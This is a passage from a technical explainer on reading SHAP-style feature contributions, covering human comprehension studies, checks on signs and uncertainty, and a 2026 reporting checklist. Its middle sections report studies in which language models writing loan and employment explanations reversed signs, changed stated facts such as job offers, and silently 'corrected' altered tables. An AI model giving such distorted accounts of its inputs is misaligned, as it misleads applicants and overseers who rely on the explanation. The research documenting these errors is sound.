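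Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, tested comprehension more directly. They randomly assigned 46 people with experience in machine learning and data science to see either SHAP charts (22 people) or LIME charts (24 people). Only 12 had used explanation methods before. The charts explained a neural network that classified Boston homes as low, medium or high priced.

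The researchers labeled the five features F1 to F5 rather than naming them, because participants in a trial run had relied on their existing beliefs about features such as the crime rate instead of reading the chart. Hiding the names made the test cleaner, but it also removed what may be a common source of error in practice.

In the first task, participants studied three low-price homes with explanations and then answered questions about two new homes, such as how the value of F1 affects the probability of "low price". A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 1. SHAP users averaged 13.7 points and LIME users 11.4, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). SHAP users scored 8.2 on the first home but only 5.6 on the second, which was closer to the boundary between two price classes.

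The researchers also asked 20 participants which home had been harder. Fifteen named the first home and said or implied that they had since learned to use the charts, but none of them had answered the questions about the second home correctly.

The closest thing to a test of the sign is a question in the next task, which asked whether the value of one feature pushed a new home towards a price class or away from it. Of the 22 SHAP users, 14 answered wrongly and 4 said they didn't know. Of the 24 LIME users, 8 answered wrongly and 6 didn't know. But the new home had no chart of its own, so participants had to work out the sign from other homes. SHAP users struggled to find the value at which a feature starts to raise the probability. LIME's charts print a range for each feature, such as 0.26 to 0.36, but SHAP charts show no such threshold, so some of the SHAP users' errors are due to the chart's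 design.

Participants also predicted which class the model would choose for two homes that it had misclassified. SHAP users were right in 15 of 44 answers and LIME users in 20 of 48, while random guessing among the three classes would be right a third of the time. After they had seen further explanations, including some of misclassified homes, correct answers rose to 23 for SHAP users and 31 for LIME users. The test homes and questions had not changed, so practice may account for part of the gain. Eight SHAP users complained that the charts had confused them and that they had been fooled by the changing scale, which produces long bars even when all the contributions are small.

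### Understanding and feeling informed

*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) reports the opinions of nine legal experts, who filled in a questionnaire about a bank's rejection of a loan application. The researchers also conducted six follow-up interviews. Eight of the nine experts judged SHAP charts for a single applicant. Most found the charts some help in understanding the decision but still had questions, and two thought the charts could mislead. The experts strongly doubted that the charts would let an applicant check whether the decision was lawful. Some would have preferred written text.

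On the questionnaire, the experts reported how well they understood the decision but didn't have to explain what any particular bar meant. They saw two SHAP plots for each applicant, one for each class. In a model with two classes the probabilities sum to 1, so the two plots contain the same contributions with opposite signs. An expert who confused the two plots would have read every bar backwards and could still have reported a good understanding. The 15 confident participants in the housing study suggest that this is a plausible concern.

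One expert thought the chart of average importance implied that moving money from a savings account to a checking account would improve the chance of getting credit, but rightly suspected that this was misleading.

The closest thing to a human error rate comes from a study of language models, *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024). Members of the research team wrote 60 explanations from tables of contributions, for comparison with the models. They got about 97% of the signs right, but seven of the 60 texts contained a mistake or an ambiguity in a feature's direction or importance. These writers knew the subject and had the signed numbers in front of them, so most readers of a chart would probably do worse.

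### When software writes the explanation

Language models can now write the text that some of the lawyers wanted. A program puts the contributions, the feature values and a description of the data into a prompt, and the model writes a few paragraphs for the applicant. Van den Bulck and colleagues cite studies in which lay readers preferred such texts to the charts and numbers behind them. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues note that the surveys they knew of asked about preferences but didn't check whether the texts matched the numbers.

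They therefore built an automatic check. A second language model reads the finished text and records what it says about each feature, and a simple calculation compares this record with the original table. It gives three scores:

- *Rank accuracy* is the share of features that the text puts in the right order of importance. Two swapped features count as two errors.
- *Sign accuracy* is the share of features for which the text gives the right direction.
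- *Value accuracy* is the share of the stated feature values, such as a loan of 48 months, that are correct.

The test used random forests, which average many decision trees, on three classification datasets. Each text covered the four features with the largest contributions. Four models available in 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large) got between 96% and 99.6% of the signs right, about as many as the human writers. A shorter prompt with the same data but less guidance on what to mention lowered sign accuracy to between 77% and 92%.

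The researchers then reversed every sign in the table, as well as the order of importance, before passing it to the models. One altered table implied that scoring goals lowers a football team's chance of having the man of the match. If a model had followed the altered table, no more than about 4% of its signs would have matched the original. Between 15% and 31% matched, so the models had often changed the signs back. In the data on students, this happened most with the number of classes a student had failed before, which is hard to present as an advantage.

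### Two ways to get a sign wrong

Real contributions can look just as odd as altered ones. The house in the earlier example was larger than average, yet its area contributed −0.1 to the price in the conditional version, and a writer relying on common sense would change that sign to positive.

Van den Bulck and colleagues tested language models on genuine contributions. They trained random forests on four datasets, covering German loan applicants, Saudi employees, Portuguese school students and American law students. From each dataset they took 100 people with an adverse decision, such as a refused loan or compulsory remedial classes. In this study a positive contribution pushes towards the adverse outcome, so a negative one is in the person's favour. The prompt included this explanation and the three largest contributions with their signs.

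| Sign accuracy | German loans | Saudi employees | Portuguese students | American law students | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0% | 99.3% | 97.7% | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.7% | 98.0% | 91.7% | 95.3% | 94.4% |
| Mistral Large (version 2512) | 81.0% | 92.3% | 88.0% | 97.3% | 89.7% |
| Ministral 14B | 67.8% | 71.7% | 72.1% | 92.8% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.5% | 64.0% | 71.0% | 89.2% | 71.2% |

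With three features per text, GPT-4o mini got nearly one direction wrong per text on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 got about one wrong in every 24 texts. The smaller models copied numbers much more reliably than they reported directions. All five stated at least 90% of the feature values correctly on every dataset.

In 86% of the errors, the text presented a favourable feature as a reason for the adverse decision. The two smallest models did this with 51% to 59% of all favourable features, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it with 3%. Every case in the study ended in an adverse decision, so the study didn't test whether the models would make the opposite error when explaining a favourable one.

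One cause is that a language model relies on what a feature value usually suggests instead of the number it was given. In the German data, having no checking account, no known savings, or a credit history labelled "critical" sounds bad but lowered the predicted risk. These three values account for 43% of the sign errors on that dataset, and GPT-4o mini never described them correctly.

The clearest case comes from the Saudi data, where having one to five years of work experience was favourable for every employee in the sample. GPT-4o mini reversed the sign in 37 of 39 texts, on the grounds that greater experience goes with stability and commitment. This explanation sounds sensible, so a reader without the table would have no reason to doubt it. The error affected women more than men. Among the women, 53% had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of the men, and the text gave the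 right direction for the most important feature for 37% of the women and 70% of the men. There was a similar gap between younger and older employees. Telling GPT-4o mini that the younger employees were older barely changed its accuracy, so the gap came from the experience values, not the stated age.

The other cause of misread signs is the need to justify the outcome. For a third of the Portuguese students, all three listed features pushed towards passing, although the decision was to send them to remedial classes. In these cases, Ministral 14B and Mistral Large tended to describe favourable features as risks. They told students who had never failed a class that they had "faced challenges in the past". In the Saudi data, GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the facts as well. It told employees with job offers from other companies that they had received few, and presented this as a weakness.

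The contributions in these cases were correct, but they are measured from the base value, while the decision depends on a threshold, which for the students was a 10% predicted chance of failing. Suppose the base value is 40% and all of a student's contributions are favourable, with a total of −25 points. The prediction is then 15%, which is still above the threshold. An accurate text would say that everything about this student lowered the predicted risk, but not by enough to bring it below the threshold. The prompt's template includes the predicted probability and the threshold but not the base value, so the models lacked a number they needed to explain the case. A high base value is plausible here because the researchers trained the forests to give both outcomes equal weight, which tends to raise the predicted chance of a rare outcome such as failing.

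The prompt may have caused errors in another way. It gave each feature value alongside the average for people who received a favourable decision, but contributions are normally measured from an average over everyone in the training data. If accepted loans last 18 months on average and all loans average 21, a 20-month loan is long compared with accepted loans, but its length can still make a favourable contribution. A language model that relied on the comparison in the prompt would then get the sign wrong.

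### Checking and correcting the drafts

A program that can compare a text with its table can also send the text back for revision. He and Martens (2026) built such a system in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* and tested it on 100 explanations of random-forest predictions from five classification datasets. DeepSeek-V3, an older model, wrote the first drafts, and the researchers kept the worst of four batches to leave room for improvement.

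In each round, a language model extracts the rank, sign and value of every feature from the draft, and ordinary code compares them with the table. The writing model then receives a list of the errors and revises its text. In the simplest design the list only names the problem, for example that the text has an error in the sign of a certain feature. A second design adds a critic that gives the correction, and a third adds another model that looks for awkward transitions and poor flow. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all the roles, two revisions had these results:

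| Design | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy | Texts with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drafts | 95.8% | 90.5% | 30 |
| Names the errors | 100% | 99.0% | 3 |
| Also gives the corrections | 99.3% | 96.0% | 9 |
| Also comments on the flow | 98.0% | 86.0% | 28 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 could correct its errors once they were named, since it could look up the right answer in its prompt. Some other models needed more help. Mistral Medium 3.1, for example, reached a sign accuracy of 97.0% in the simplest design and 99.3% when it also received the corrections. In a test with up to ten rounds, most models made nearly all their progress in the first two revisions.

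The reviewing model's advice on flow undid much of the improvement. It suggested grouping similar features, which put them out of order of importance, and sometimes even reversing a feature's direction to match common sense. In one early draft, a lack of family support counted in a student's favour in the table but against the student in the text. A reviewer that checks only whether sentences sound right will tend to approve such an error.

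Some of the remaining errors arose because the extracting model misread a correct text, usually when words such as "slightly" and "minor" left the order of importance unclear. Letting five models vote on each extraction cut the number of texts counted as faulty in the simplest design from three to one. But DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp was already the best at reading difficult texts, and letting weaker models outvote it made several of its results worse.

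Errors that the checker misses are more serious, because nobody corrects them. He and Martens didn't look for these. They relied on an earlier test by Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, in which the checker flagged all 60 texts written from scrambled tables and wrongly flagged only one of 53 correct ones. But scrambling usually produces several errors in one text, and a single reversed sign is easier to miss. The final scores also come from the same checker that guided the revisions, so an error it regularly misses would stay in the text and not show up in the score. A hand check of 100 texts by Van den Bulck and colleagues is reassuring, because it found that a similar extraction was fully correct for 94 of them, with only one mistake about a sign.

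### How far the numbers carry over

All three studies looked at explanations of classifiers. The second kind of error may be rarer in regression, because a prediction such as a house price doesn't usually come with a rejection to justify. The first kind can occur whenever a contribution goes against expectations, which happens often in regression models.

The error rates also depend heavily on the choice of model. He and Martens used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Van den Bulck and colleagues generated their texts at the end of October 2026, but none of their five models was among the strongest then available, and one, GPT-4o mini, dates from July 2024. The 71% is therefore a poor guide to what the best models can do. It is more relevant to a bank that wants a cheap model, or one small enough to run on its own computers so that it doesn't have to send customers' data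 elsewhere. GPT-4o mini cost $0.30 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, compared with $7.50 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

An explanation can get a perfect score and still contain the most important misreading, which is to treat a contribution as the effect of changing a feature. Van den Bulck and colleagues print a letter that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to an applicant for a 48-month loan, and it scores 100% for rank, sign and value. The letter also states that longer loans significantly increase the perceived risk and recommends asking for something closer to 18 months (the prompt had asked for advice). Both claims may be right for this model, but they don't follow from the contribution, which only compares 48 months with the background data. The sign score counts the letter as correct because it says that the loan's length worked against the applicant.

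Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to test such added reasons by their *perplexity*, a measure of how unlikely a piece of text is according to a language model. When they rewrote 47 reasons by hand to make them unreasonable, the perplexity rose for all but five. But when the models wrote from tables with reversed signs, the perplexity of their reasons didn't rise consistently, and for two of the four models it fell. The models had either found plausible reasons for the wrong signs or corrected the signs without saying so. He and Martens also found perplexity unhelpful and dropped it. A measure of plausibility can also miss a sign that the model itself reversed. When GPT-4o mini reversed the sign, it gave the reason that "greater experience brings stability", which would easily pass such a test.

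## How can a contribution be checked and put into words?

A wrong sign can have a convincing explanation, so the sign has to be checked against the numbers and the model. Six checks catch most common mistakes. Their order matters because a later check means little if an earlier one has failed.

### Six checks, in order

1. *Name the explained output and its units.* This catches a contribution to log price that someone reads as money, or a contribution to a cost that someone reads as good news. It also prevents false comparisons between methods. In *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025), SHAP explains a classifier's score before its conversion to a probability, while LIME explains the probability, and for a neural network the two can have opposite signs.

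2. *Add the base value and all the contributions, and compare the total with the prediction.* A mismatch can mean that the contributions are on a log scale, that the base value is missing, or that the numbers belong to another row or an older model. Sarpong and Commey call this check trivial for methods that have the sum property by construction, and it can't detect a wrong division among the features.

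3. *Describe the background data.* Give the source and number of the rows, their mean prediction, and the mean of every feature that the explanation mentions. This catches an "average" that isn't the one the reader has in mind, such as the average of a bank's rejected applicants.

4. *State the version, marginal or conditional.* This catches the belief that a model must use every feature that gets credit, which isn't true of the conditional version.

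5. *Recompute with another plausible background.* This catches a sign that holds for only one comparison. For the house of 90 square metres and 10 years, both signs flipped when the new estate replaced the town. Sarpong and Commey don't regard such a change as a failure of the method, unless the researcher left the reference unstated or presented the result as independent of it. If the signs change, the honest report gives both results and names both groups.

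6. *If the question is what would happen if a feature changed, change it and run the model.* This catches the use of a sign as a direction. At 11 years old the house gets a prediction of 269 instead of 270, and at 100 square metres it gets 290.

The same order helps when two analysts get opposite signs for one row. Sarpong and Commey suggest first checking that both analysts explained the same output and defined the features in the same way, then comparing their value functions and references. Each analyst then measures the approximation error against a run that uses more computation. The methods really disagree only if none of these checks accounts for the opposite signs.

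### Running the model along one feature

The sixth check gives the prediction for one changed value, and repeating it for many values gives an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. The analyst makes, say, 50 copies of the explained row, gives each copy a different value of one feature, leaves the other features unchanged, and plots the 50 predictions against those values. The curve's slope at the row's own value is the local slope, and the rest of the curve shows over what range of values the slope keeps the same sign.

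The curve's height at the row's own value, minus its average height over the feature's background values, equals the step that the feature makes when it becomes known last. In an additive model, all of the feature's steps are equal, so this difference is its marginal contribution. If the difference does not equal the marginal contribution, the feature interacts with others.

The earlier model x₁ × x₂ illustrates this for the row (2, −1), with background means of 1 and 3. With x₂ held at −1, the curve for x₁ is the falling line −x₁. Its height is −2 at the row's value and −1 on average, a difference of −1, but the contribution of x₁ is +1. This mismatch shows that the features interact, and the curve's downward slope shows that raising x₁ lowers this prediction.

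For a tree model, the curve is a staircase. A small change in the feature may leave the prediction unchanged, while a slightly larger one would cross a threshold and change it. The model file lists these thresholds, so running the model once between each neighbouring pair gives the complete curve.

Like the marginal version, the curve can include impossible rows, so it's safer to plot only the range where similar houses exist. The curve also describes the model, not the housing market.

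### How many runs are enough?

Bilodeau and colleagues follow their impossibility theorem with a guarantee for this kind of direct querying. It covers whether the prediction responds to a feature at all near the explained row, which is a simpler question than the direction of the response. The user wants to distinguish a model whose prediction stays constant within a distance δ of that row from one whose prediction changes by at least ε somewhere in that range. The guarantee assumes that the prediction never changes faster than L per unit of the feature.

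The test draws n random values from the range, runs the model on each, and reports a response if any run shows a large enough change. Its worst-case performance is

specificity = 1

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

The check never gives a false alarm when the model ignores the feature. If the model does respond to it, the check fails only if every run misses the stretch where the prediction differs. That stretch has a minimum width because the prediction can't jump back to its old level. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each run has a 40% chance of finding the change, so five runs have a 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, chance of finding it.

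Their own example has ten features and the same limits, a 5% change in the features and a 1% change in the output. It takes roughly 20,000 runs to reach a sensitivity above 90%. It needs so many more runs because the prediction might respond only when all ten features move together, and a random run has a chance of about 0.4¹⁰, or one in 9,500, of producing the required combination. Testing the ten features one at a time would take about 50 runs but could miss such a joint effect.

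For most tabular models, 20,000 runs take seconds. Because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, the method is impractical for searching all combinations of 50 features, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that no other test can do much better in the worst case. But someone with a specific question about one house rarely needs such a search. The assumption about L is a bigger obstacle, since few users know how steep their model can be, and tree models have jumps. For trees, the list of thresholds solves this problem for a single feature.

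### When a sign is too uncertain to report

A contribution can pass all six checks and still change sign in another run. The variation can come from the algorithm, the background sample or the model's training.

Some algorithms estimate Shapley values by sampling. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, KernelSHAP, which works with any model, has sampling error, while the linear formula and the marginal tree method have none once the background is fixed. Repeating a sampled calculation with new random seeds shows how much the result varies, but it doesn't reveal bias, and every conditional method in the survey has some bias.

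Even an exact algorithm's result depends on which background rows it uses. A marginal contribution is an average over those rows, so its standard error is the standard deviation of the single-row contributions divided by the square root of the number of rows. If the town's house sizes are spread evenly from 50 to 150 square metres, the single-row contributions of size have a standard deviation of about 58. A random sample of 100 rows, the most that SHAP keeps by default, then gives a standard error of 5.8.

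For the house of 90 square metres, the contribution of −20 is more than three standard errors below zero, so its sign is reliable. A house of 98 square metres should get a contribution of −4, but about one sample in four would give it a positive one. With 1,000 background rows, the standard error falls to 1.8, so −4 is just over two standard errors below zero.

*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) also found that larger samples made SHAP explanations of deep learning models more stable. Over 100 runs at each size, the explanations fluctuated less with backgrounds of 1,000 rows than with backgrounds of 100. The rankings were more reliable for the most and least important features than for those in the middle.

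*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* describes a loan applicant whom a model rejected with high confidence. One SHAP run listed the credit amount, existing credit lines and the loan's duration as the top three features. Another run, with the same model and applicant, listed savings, the checking account and credit history. The study compared five runs with 100 background rows each. Rerunning SHAP generally changed the explanations more than retraining the model did on datasets of about 45,000 rows, while retraining generally changed them more on datasets with fewer than 1,000 rows.

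Replacing the random background with a few cluster centres made the reruns more alike, but it could also move them far from the result for the full training data, so agreement between runs is not enough to confirm a contribution. The study measured rankings and distances and did not measure how often signs changed, but small contributions are clearly the most likely to change sign.

### Equally accurate models with different signs

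Retraining the model matters because correlated features can replace one another. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, found unstable importance rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. If two features are interchangeable, the random seed determines which one the model relies on more, and their order can flip in up to half of the retrainings. Caraker and colleagues suggest training at least five models to find unstable pairs. Averaging over 25 or more models reduced the rate of flips to below 1%, although interchangeable features are then ranked as tied.

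Their rankings use average importance, which has no sign, but the signs of contributions can change for the same reason. The earlier models x₁, x₂ and 3x₁ − 2x₂ made the same predictions for every row that could occur, but the sign of x₂'s contribution differed between them.

In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) consider all models of a given type whose error stays below a chosen limit, and report only statements that hold for every one of them. They first check that the models agree on whether the prediction lies above or below the base value. They then keep a feature in the explanation only if its contribution has the same sign in all the models.

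In a test with five neural networks of similar accuracy, one feature had no influence on the true target. Its average contribution was −0.15, which a chart would show as a small negative bar. Its contribution was positive in some networks and negative in others, so the method left it out.

Checking every good model sounds impossible, but for some types there is a shortcut. In an additive regression, the lowest and highest contributions are

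fitted contribution ± √(extra error allowed) × a factor for this row and feature

so the sign holds if the fitted contribution is larger than the margin. A random forest's contribution is the average of its trees' contributions. If an acceptable forest may use any m or more of 1,000 trees, its lowest possible contribution is therefore the average of the m lowest.

Laberge and colleagues applied the first shortcut to the sale prices of 1,446 houses, allowing an increase in error that they put at $200. For the cheapest house, which sold for $52,000, the good models predicted prices from $40,000 to $83,000. Having no garage contributed negatively in the best-fitting model but not in all the other good models, so the final explanation omits it. The same feature had a reliable sign for a house that sold for $466,000, whose very large garage contributed positively in every good model.

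A higher limit admits more models and leaves fewer statements. Laberge and colleagues therefore plot how many statements remain at each limit and choose a limit where a slight increase would change little.

Newer methods give an interval for each contribution. In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) keep a tree's splits fixed and calculate how far its contributions could move if the training data had included a few more cases with unknown outcomes. If 20 of the 60 training cases in a leaf are positive, the leaf predicts 20/60. With one more unknown case in the leaf, the prediction could be anything from 20/61 to 21/61.

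They added two such cases to a diabetes model, placing them where they would change a contribution most. For one patient, glucose contributed +0.357, with an interval from 0.334 to 0.365. Blood pressure contributed +0.001, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.001, so only the sign for glucose is worth reporting.

These intervals don't account for how new data might change the splits. They also rely on yes-or-no outcomes, whereas a house price has no fixed upper limit. For a price model, it's more practical to retrain on resampled training data and take the range of contributions. Zhu and colleagues also do this, with 100 retrainings. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) develops confidence intervals too, but for mean absolute and mean squared contributions, which have no sign. Rows unlike the training data need the most caution because uncertain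 predictions there produce unstable contributions, according to evidence cited in *RoSHAP* (2026).

Whether retraining is a useful check depends on the question. If a bank used a particular model to refuse a loan, the applicant is entitled to know what that model did, even if another model would give the opposite sign. Variation from the algorithm and the background sample still matters here. Someone who wants to learn about house prices in general has no reason to prefer one good model to another, so a sign that changes between them isn't a finding about house prices.

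### From a number to a sentence

A correct sentence about a contribution names the comparison, the amount and the model. The first three rows of the table use the linear house model and the town, with prices in thousands. The fourth uses the log-price example, and the last uses the house with a contribution whose sign was uncertain.

| Contribution | Wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| +20 for an age of 10 years | Age raises the price. | The model predicts 20 thousand more for this house than it would if the house had the town's average age of 30 years. |
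| −20 for a size of 90 square metres | Size lowers the price. | The model predicts 20 thousand less for this house than it would at the town's average size of 100 square metres. |
| 0 for a size of 100 square metres | Size has no effect on the price. | This house is of average size for the town, so its size moves the model's prediction neither up nor down from the town's average. |
| +0.3 for size, on the log scale | Size adds 0.3 thousand to the price. | Compared with the model's geometric mean prediction of 240 thousand, the size of this house multiplies the predicted price by about 1.35. |
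| −4 for a size of 98 square metres, standard error 5.8 | The house loses 4 thousand because of its size. | With only 100 of the town's houses for comparison, the contribution of size to this prediction could have either sign. |

"Age raises the price" fails on all three counts. Without the comparison, it sounds like a statement about getting older. It also leaves out the equally large contribution from size that cancels the 20 thousand, and it presents a prediction as a claim about the housing market. If the reader may want to act on the explanation, it helps to add a second sentence from the sixth check: "Each further year lowers the predicted price by 1 thousand."

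The phrase "than it would if" is correct here because the model is linear. In the product model, the features interact, so a correct sentence for the row (2, −1) is less vivid: "Of the difference of −5 between this prediction and the model's average, the Shapley calculation assigns +1 to x₁ and −6 to x₂." A zero needs a different sentence if it comes from steps that cancel, as it did for the honours student. The individual curve helps tell the cases apart.

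Sarpong and Commey list three kinds of claim from published applied papers that no standard attribution method supports without strong further assumptions. For the house, these would be the claims that its age caused the high prediction, that one more year would raise the prediction by 20, and that age matters more than size for house prices. The second claim is false. The first is more defensible than they allow if it refers only to the program, because the program's inputs do cause its output. But few readers would take it so narrowly, and writing "the model predicts" avoids the problem.

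### The 2026 reporting checklist

In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use contributions. They do not present it as an agreed standard. Seven of the items matter most in tabular regression, and covering them for the house takes only a few lines.

| Item | Entry for the house |
|---|---|
| R1, model and output | Linear model; predicted price in thousands; one house |
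| R2, features and display | Size in square metres and age in years; signed contributions, not rescaled |
| R3, reference | All houses in the town; mean size 100, mean age 30 |
| R4, value function | Marginal |
| R5 and R7, calculation and its error | Exact linear formula; no sampling |
| R10, known problems | Any correlation between size and age |

R2 needs more care if the model includes the district, because the signs depend on whether the report treats the district as one feature or as several columns. For a sampled method, R7 covers the number of samples, the random seeds and the variance.

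The remaining items are the mathematical properties of the method (R6), a sanity check (R8), and a measure of faithfulness or stability (R9). One sanity check replaces the model's learned parameters with random ones and tests whether the explanation changes. Exact Shapley values will normally change, so for a regression on tabular data this check mainly catches programming errors, such as explaining an old copy of the model.

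In one worked example, Sarpong and Commey explain a 14-column credit-risk model with the marginal tree method and 1,000 reference rows. Under R10 they warn that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. Under R7 they report exact computation without sampling error. That is true for those 1,000 rows, but if the rows are a random sample of the training data, another sample would give slightly different contributions, and the smallest could change sign. The checklist also has no separate item for variation between retrained models, which Sarpong and Commey leave as an open problem. An analyst who reports a small contribution should therefore add its standard error and, if the claim goes beyond one model, its range over several retrainings.
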